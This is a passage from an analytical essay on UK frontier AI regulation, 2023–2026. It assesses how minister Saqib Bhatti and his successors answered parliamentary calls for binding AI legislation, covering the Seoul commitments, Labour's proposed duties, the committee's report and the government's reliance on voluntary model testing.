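Regulators produced the plans ministers had asked for. The trade body techUK counted 12 on 30 April, and the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) listed 13 the next day. All 13 came from the regulators that had received ministers' letters, according to LexBlog's *Background*. To that extent, Bhatti was right to be confident that they would deliver. But lawyers found "wide variation" in how engaged the regulators were with AI, according to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024). The government's list also left out the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which Bhatti had named in December as a partner in tackling biased recruitment software. The steering committee was due that spring, but on 1 May the government was still describing it as "proposals".

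When asked in spring 2024 how much of the £10 million it had allocated, DSIT said in a written answer that it was still designing the mechanism for allocating it (Parallel Parliament). It expected to launch the fund in the summer and spread the money over two financial years. Regulators therefore wrote their April plans before receiving any of it, and Sunak called the election before the fund was due to open.

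At the February meeting, Yatin Mahandru of the technology company Cognizant questioned whether publicly funded regulators could keep pace with private companies. The Commons science committee shared his concern, and in its 28 May report it called the £10 million "clearly insufficient". If the money were divided equally among the 14 regulators it counted, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

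That comparison is not very informative, because a regulator does not need to match the revenue of the companies it supervises. Some regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority, are also funded by fees from the firms they regulate. It is more useful to calculate an equal share for each regulator, which would be roughly £700,000 over two years, enough for a handful of specialists. Dame Melanie Dawes, the head of Ofcom, told the committee that the Treasury had held Ofcom to a flat cash budget for years, and that Ofcom would need new resources to do more on AI. The committee suggested a levy on industry.

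Bhatti's own party, the Conservatives, held six of the committee's eleven seats, and one of those members was Stephen Metcalfe, who had chaired the February meeting. The committee thought it was right to work through existing regulators, but it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if that approach fell short. It asked what would trigger that decision, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also proposed quarterly reports to Parliament on whether the conditions had been met, which would have let MPs check a minister's claim that the time was not right to legislate.

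The committee welcomed the promised search for gaps in regulators' powers, but pointed out that it had come too late for this Parliament to fix any it found. Labour ministers inherited the recommendations. In January 2025 they agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and promised to consult on it shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reported that they announced £2.7 million that September to help regulators develop their capabilities.

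## How did he answer calls for binding legislation, and did his answers hold up?

Bhatti first took questions on AI legislation on 15 November 2023, two days after his appointment and eight days after a King's Speech that included no AI bill. He said the government might legislate one day but had to understand the risks first, and his answer had hardly changed by the following May.

### The missing bill

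Preet Kaur Gill, a Labour and Co-operative MP, asked what the government was doing to regulate AI, and Bhatti listed the white paper, the central risk function and the AI Safety Institute. She then described a fake audio recording of Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, circulating online. According to Parallel Parliament, she asked whether Bhatti recognised the "urgent need for binding, not voluntary, regulation of frontier AI". Bhatti said he shared her concerns, mentioned another fake, of the Leader of the Opposition, and said the government was working with media organisations and online platforms. He did not mention binding rules or frontier AI.

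Gill's example made this easier for him, because cloning a politician's voice does not take a frontier model. Duties on the developers of the most capable systems might not have prevented the recording. Bhatti could fairly have said so, but he would still have needed to answer her about frontier AI.

Other MPs asked about the legislation mentioned in the white paper. A Conservative asked why ministers were not implementing "their suggestion" of a law to empower regulators, and Bhatti offered him a meeting. Another MP called it a "commitment" and asked why it was not in the King's Speech. "Suggestion" was closer to the white paper's text, since DSIT had expected to legislate for the "due regard" duty but had kept the option of not doing so.

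According to Parallel Parliament, Bhatti told the second MP that the government was "not saying that there will not be any legislation in the future", but that ministers needed "first to understand the risks and then to adapt accordingly". That is a sensible reason to delay a law on frontier AI, but it does not explain why there was no duty on regulators. DSIT had made that duty depend on how well regulators applied the principles without it, which has little to do with the risks of new models. The Commons science committee had asked in August for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" to underpin the white paper's approach, as it recalled in *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023).

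An opposition MP then pointed out that the Prime Minister had warned that terrorists could use AI to build chemical or biological weapons, and asked whether Donelan, who was visiting the United States, would learn from the Biden administration's action on AI. Bhatti said the response would be "contextual and proportionate", as he had told the MP who asked about the King's Speech, and that the US saw Britain as a global leader. His point about Britain's reputation did not address whether its rules could deal with the danger the Prime Minister had described.

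A month later Donelan told the science committee that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. Her reason, according to UK Parliament's transcript, was that the next models would arrive within six months, while "it takes about a year to legislate in this country". This was a good argument for having a voluntary scheme ready for those models. But she also said that every nation would eventually have to legislate, in which case the year it takes to pass a law is a reason to start drafting early.

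On 22 November 2023, Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill in the Lords to create an AI Authority, which would work with existing regulators and monitor how the rules were working. Privacy Laws & Business's *Bill proposes an AI Authority* reports that the bill would also have required any business developing, deploying or using AI to appoint an AI officer to ensure safe and non-discriminatory use. At the second reading in March 2024, recorded in Hansard, Holmes rejected the "false dichotomy" between heavy regulation and none. But his bill went much further than Gill's request. Read literally, it would have required even a small shop using a chatbot to appoint an AI officer, so the government's concern about burdens on business applied more strongly to it than to a law covering a handful of frontier developers.

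### The Seoul commitments

Bhatti made his statement on the Seoul summit on 23 May 2024, the day after Sunak called the election. Its main news was that 16 companies, from countries including the US and China, had signed voluntary frontier AI safety commitments. Streetguide's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a copy of the parliamentary record, gives the terms as he described them. Developers that had not already published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would explain how the company measured the risks of its models, which severe risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below those thresholds. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

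Outsiders can at least hold a company to a threshold it has published. But each company would set its own threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and would decide for itself whether a model had crossed it. Governments separately agreed to develop shared thresholds, which might cover models that could evade human oversight or help someone acquire a biological weapon.

Later in the session Bhatti told the Conservative MP Mark Logan that the companies had agreed not to deploy or develop models "that test the thresholds". He overstated the commitment, which let a company carry on with a risky model if it believed its safeguards were good enough.

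Chris Bryant, responding for Labour, asked what legal force the shared thresholds would have in the UK and whether developers were still "marking their own homework". He also asked whether they had kept their Bletchley promises, particularly to share models with the AI Safety Institute before release. He pointed out that Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the scientific report the government had commissioned, thought more regulatory measures were obviously necessary.

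Bhatti spent much of his reply on AI in healthcare. He accepted that the agreements were voluntary but did not say what legal force the thresholds would have, or whether the companies had shared their models. In his statement he had said only that the institute had carried out its first tests before release, not how many developers had taken part. Greg Clark had put a similar question to Donelan on 17 April. According to Hansard, she replied that which models the institute was testing was commercially sensitive. Ministers could have said whether every developer had complied without naming any models.

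### Labour's three duties

Bryant said a Labour government would require the most powerful frontier AI companies to report to the government before training models above a capability threshold, test and evaluate their models for safety, and maintain strong information security.

Bhatti replied that the government would "not be afraid to legislate when the time is right", and said that Labour kept talking about legislation but "cannot tell us what they would legislate for". Bryant called across the chamber, "We just told you. You should have listened." Bhatti then objected instead that there was "no robust detail".

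The first version was wrong, since Bryant had listed the duties minutes earlier. The second was fair. A company cannot measure the capabilities of a model it has not yet trained, so a duty to report beforehand needs a substitute measure, such as the amount of computing power the company plans to use. Bryant did not suggest one, or say who would do the testing, which body would enforce the duties, what the penalties would be, or whether a bad result would block a model's release. Without such a block, a company could report that a model was dangerous and still release it.

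But Bhatti was asking an opposition spokesman for some details that his own department had yet to produce. DSIT's February outline had also left open who would enforce the duties.

The SNP's Kirsty Blackman said the country had waited 30 years for an Online Safety Act and asked Bhatti to promise that "regulations, rather than declarations" on AI would not take as long. He replied, after a remark about copyright, that he would "not be making a commitment at the Dispatch Box today" but was confident "we will get there". It is unclear whether he was refusing a timetable for AI rules or a promise on copyright, which she had also raised. With an election six weeks away, he could not have bound the next government to a date, but he could have said how long a wait he would consider too long.

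### When would the time be right?

Bhatti's case for waiting rested on three premises: an early law would go out of date or deter innovation, voluntary testing would control the risks in the meantime, and ministers would recognise when to act.

Donelan made the first argument most bluntly in April 2024, when she said the government would not produce "out-of-date legislation as a gimmick". The science partly supported her. Bhatti told MPs that Bengio's interim report had found limitations in every method of assessing the risks of advanced models, and disagreement among experts about what AI could already do. A law that made companies pass a particular test might have kept a poor test in use after better ones were developed.

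A duty to report, by contrast, does not depend on settled science. If developers had to tell the government about large training runs, ministers would learn more about the risks they said they needed to understand before legislating. Parliament can also leave technical thresholds to secondary legislation, which ministers can update without a new Act.

Bhatti cited £2 billion of recent investment as evidence that his approach encouraged innovation, naming CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. But neither was a leading developer of frontier models, so Labour's proposed duties would probably not have applied to them. Not all businesses saw rules as a deterrent, either. Dame Nia Griffith, a Labour MP, had told Donelan in April that the Federation of Small Businesses considered a regulatory framework urgent.

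Better evidence on deterrence came later. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of new UK powers, cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The gap is consistent with the view that stricter rules reduce a country's access to new models. But it is small, and the EU's AI Act may not account for all of it, since the UK had delays without a similar law.

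The second premise was already in doubt when Bhatti spoke. A Commons science committee report, ordered for printing on the day of his statement, warned of reported problems with the AI Safety Institute's access to models. Rowe summarised the report more strongly in *MPs on AI*, writing that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. Bhatti could truthfully say that testing had begun, but his critics wanted to know whether a developer with a worrying model would have to submit it, and he could not say that it would. He could cite scientific uncertainty as a reason not to legislate early, but it was also a reason not to rely on tests, whether voluntary or compulsory.

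Bhatti did not say in November or May what would trigger legislation. The consultation response had set out conditions for legislating, but gave no number or date. When Griffith asked Donelan for a timetable, Donelan replied that Griffith was "getting confused between regulation and legislation", then added that "we will legislate", without saying when.

Bhatti came closest to naming a trigger for legislation in February, when he warned developers who might stop taking part in testing. His warning concerned only the companies' behaviour, not their models' capabilities, so it did not cover a model that became dangerous while every developer was co-operating fully. MPs also could not tell whether the condition had already been met unless ministers said publicly when a company had refused access.

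### Labour in office

After Labour won the election, ministers agreed in January 2025 that AI-specific legislation was needed, but by that November they had stopped indicating when it would come. On 17 November a minister told the Lords, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Five days earlier Kanishka Narayan had begun a written answer with "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to Parallel Parliament. Donelan had made the same point to Griffith, saying the country already had "a plethora of regulation".

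Peers raised the delay in a debate secured by Lord Holmes on 4 June 2026. One complained that ministers were legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament). Lord Harper, a minister in Sunak's government, still supported common principles applied by existing regulators and opposed a single AI regulator. Labour's delay makes Bhatti's complaint about missing detail look stronger than it did in 2024, because a party with a finished plan could have introduced a bill soon after taking office.

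Labour's position began to shift in the autumn of 2026, as AI agents caused more serious incidents. On 23 September Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He went further in a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), telling MPs that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology and that the government was planning for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm.

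In the same statement he said ministers had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. They succeeded, and the AI Security Institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So the voluntary system Bhatti had defended was still producing results nearly three years after Bletchley. But the government had to negotiate to keep its access, and a legal right would have strengthened Britain's formal position, though perhaps not its access in practice.

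A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand AI cyber incidents and stop them happening again, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith gives a more alarming account, in which the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and penalise those that refused. It could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

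On Smith's reading, these would be the kind of binding measures on AI developers that Gill had asked for, though they would apply only if a model was used in an essential service. They would also fit the sector-led approach, since ministers would be extending an existing regime to close a gap. The government was leaving details to secondary legislation, a method that could have eased Donelan's fear that a law would go out of date.

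### The committee's ten gaps and the business secretary's answer

Byrne's committee began its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of four developers. Seven of its eleven members were Labour MPs. On 18 November the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), two months after the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill on different grounds.

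The committee praised the AI Security Institute but said the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It argued that voluntary co-operation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Co-operation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that they will act when they disagree with the government about a model's safety. Ministers had not addressed this last case in their answers in 2024. A company can let the institute test its model, hear that the model is dangerous, disagree and release it without breaking off co-operation.

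The committee identified ten gaps, and several correspond to what Bryant had promised or left out:

| Labour's proposal in May 2024 | What Bryant left open | Related gaps in the committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Report before training above a capability threshold | How to set the threshold | No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds |
| Safety testing and evaluation | Who tests, and what follows a bad result | No statutory access to models, independent verification or power to halt deployment |
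| Strong information security | What standard to apply | Insufficient controls on training and containment |

The other gaps included incident reporting, liability and protection for whistleblowers. The committee said the UK might need several approaches at once to close them, including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. It also acknowledged that this would be difficult in practice, mainly because US and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models.

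In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, responded to wider calls for legislation, including one from Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, who wanted independent testing before release to become an established requirement. His main argument was that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, because Britain might lose access to them. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

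The fear is reasonable, since developers can withhold a product from a middle-sized market, and Britain needs the strongest models to find weaknesses in its computer systems. But if early access depends on Britain not creating a regulator, the voluntary system is less secure than ministers suggested in 2024. Judging by the 11% figure for the EU, a large market can probably impose binding rules and still receive most new models on time. Britain is a smaller market, though, and a compulsory test before release would be a stricter condition. Byrne told Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

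Reynolds's argument also differed from Bhatti's. Bhatti wanted to wait until the government understood the risks, a reason that weakens as knowledge improves. Reynolds's objection would apply for as long as the leading developers are abroad, however well the government understood the risks. That leaves an international agreement as the main route to binding rules. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that ministers hope to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate one, the Manchester Compact, and that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish.
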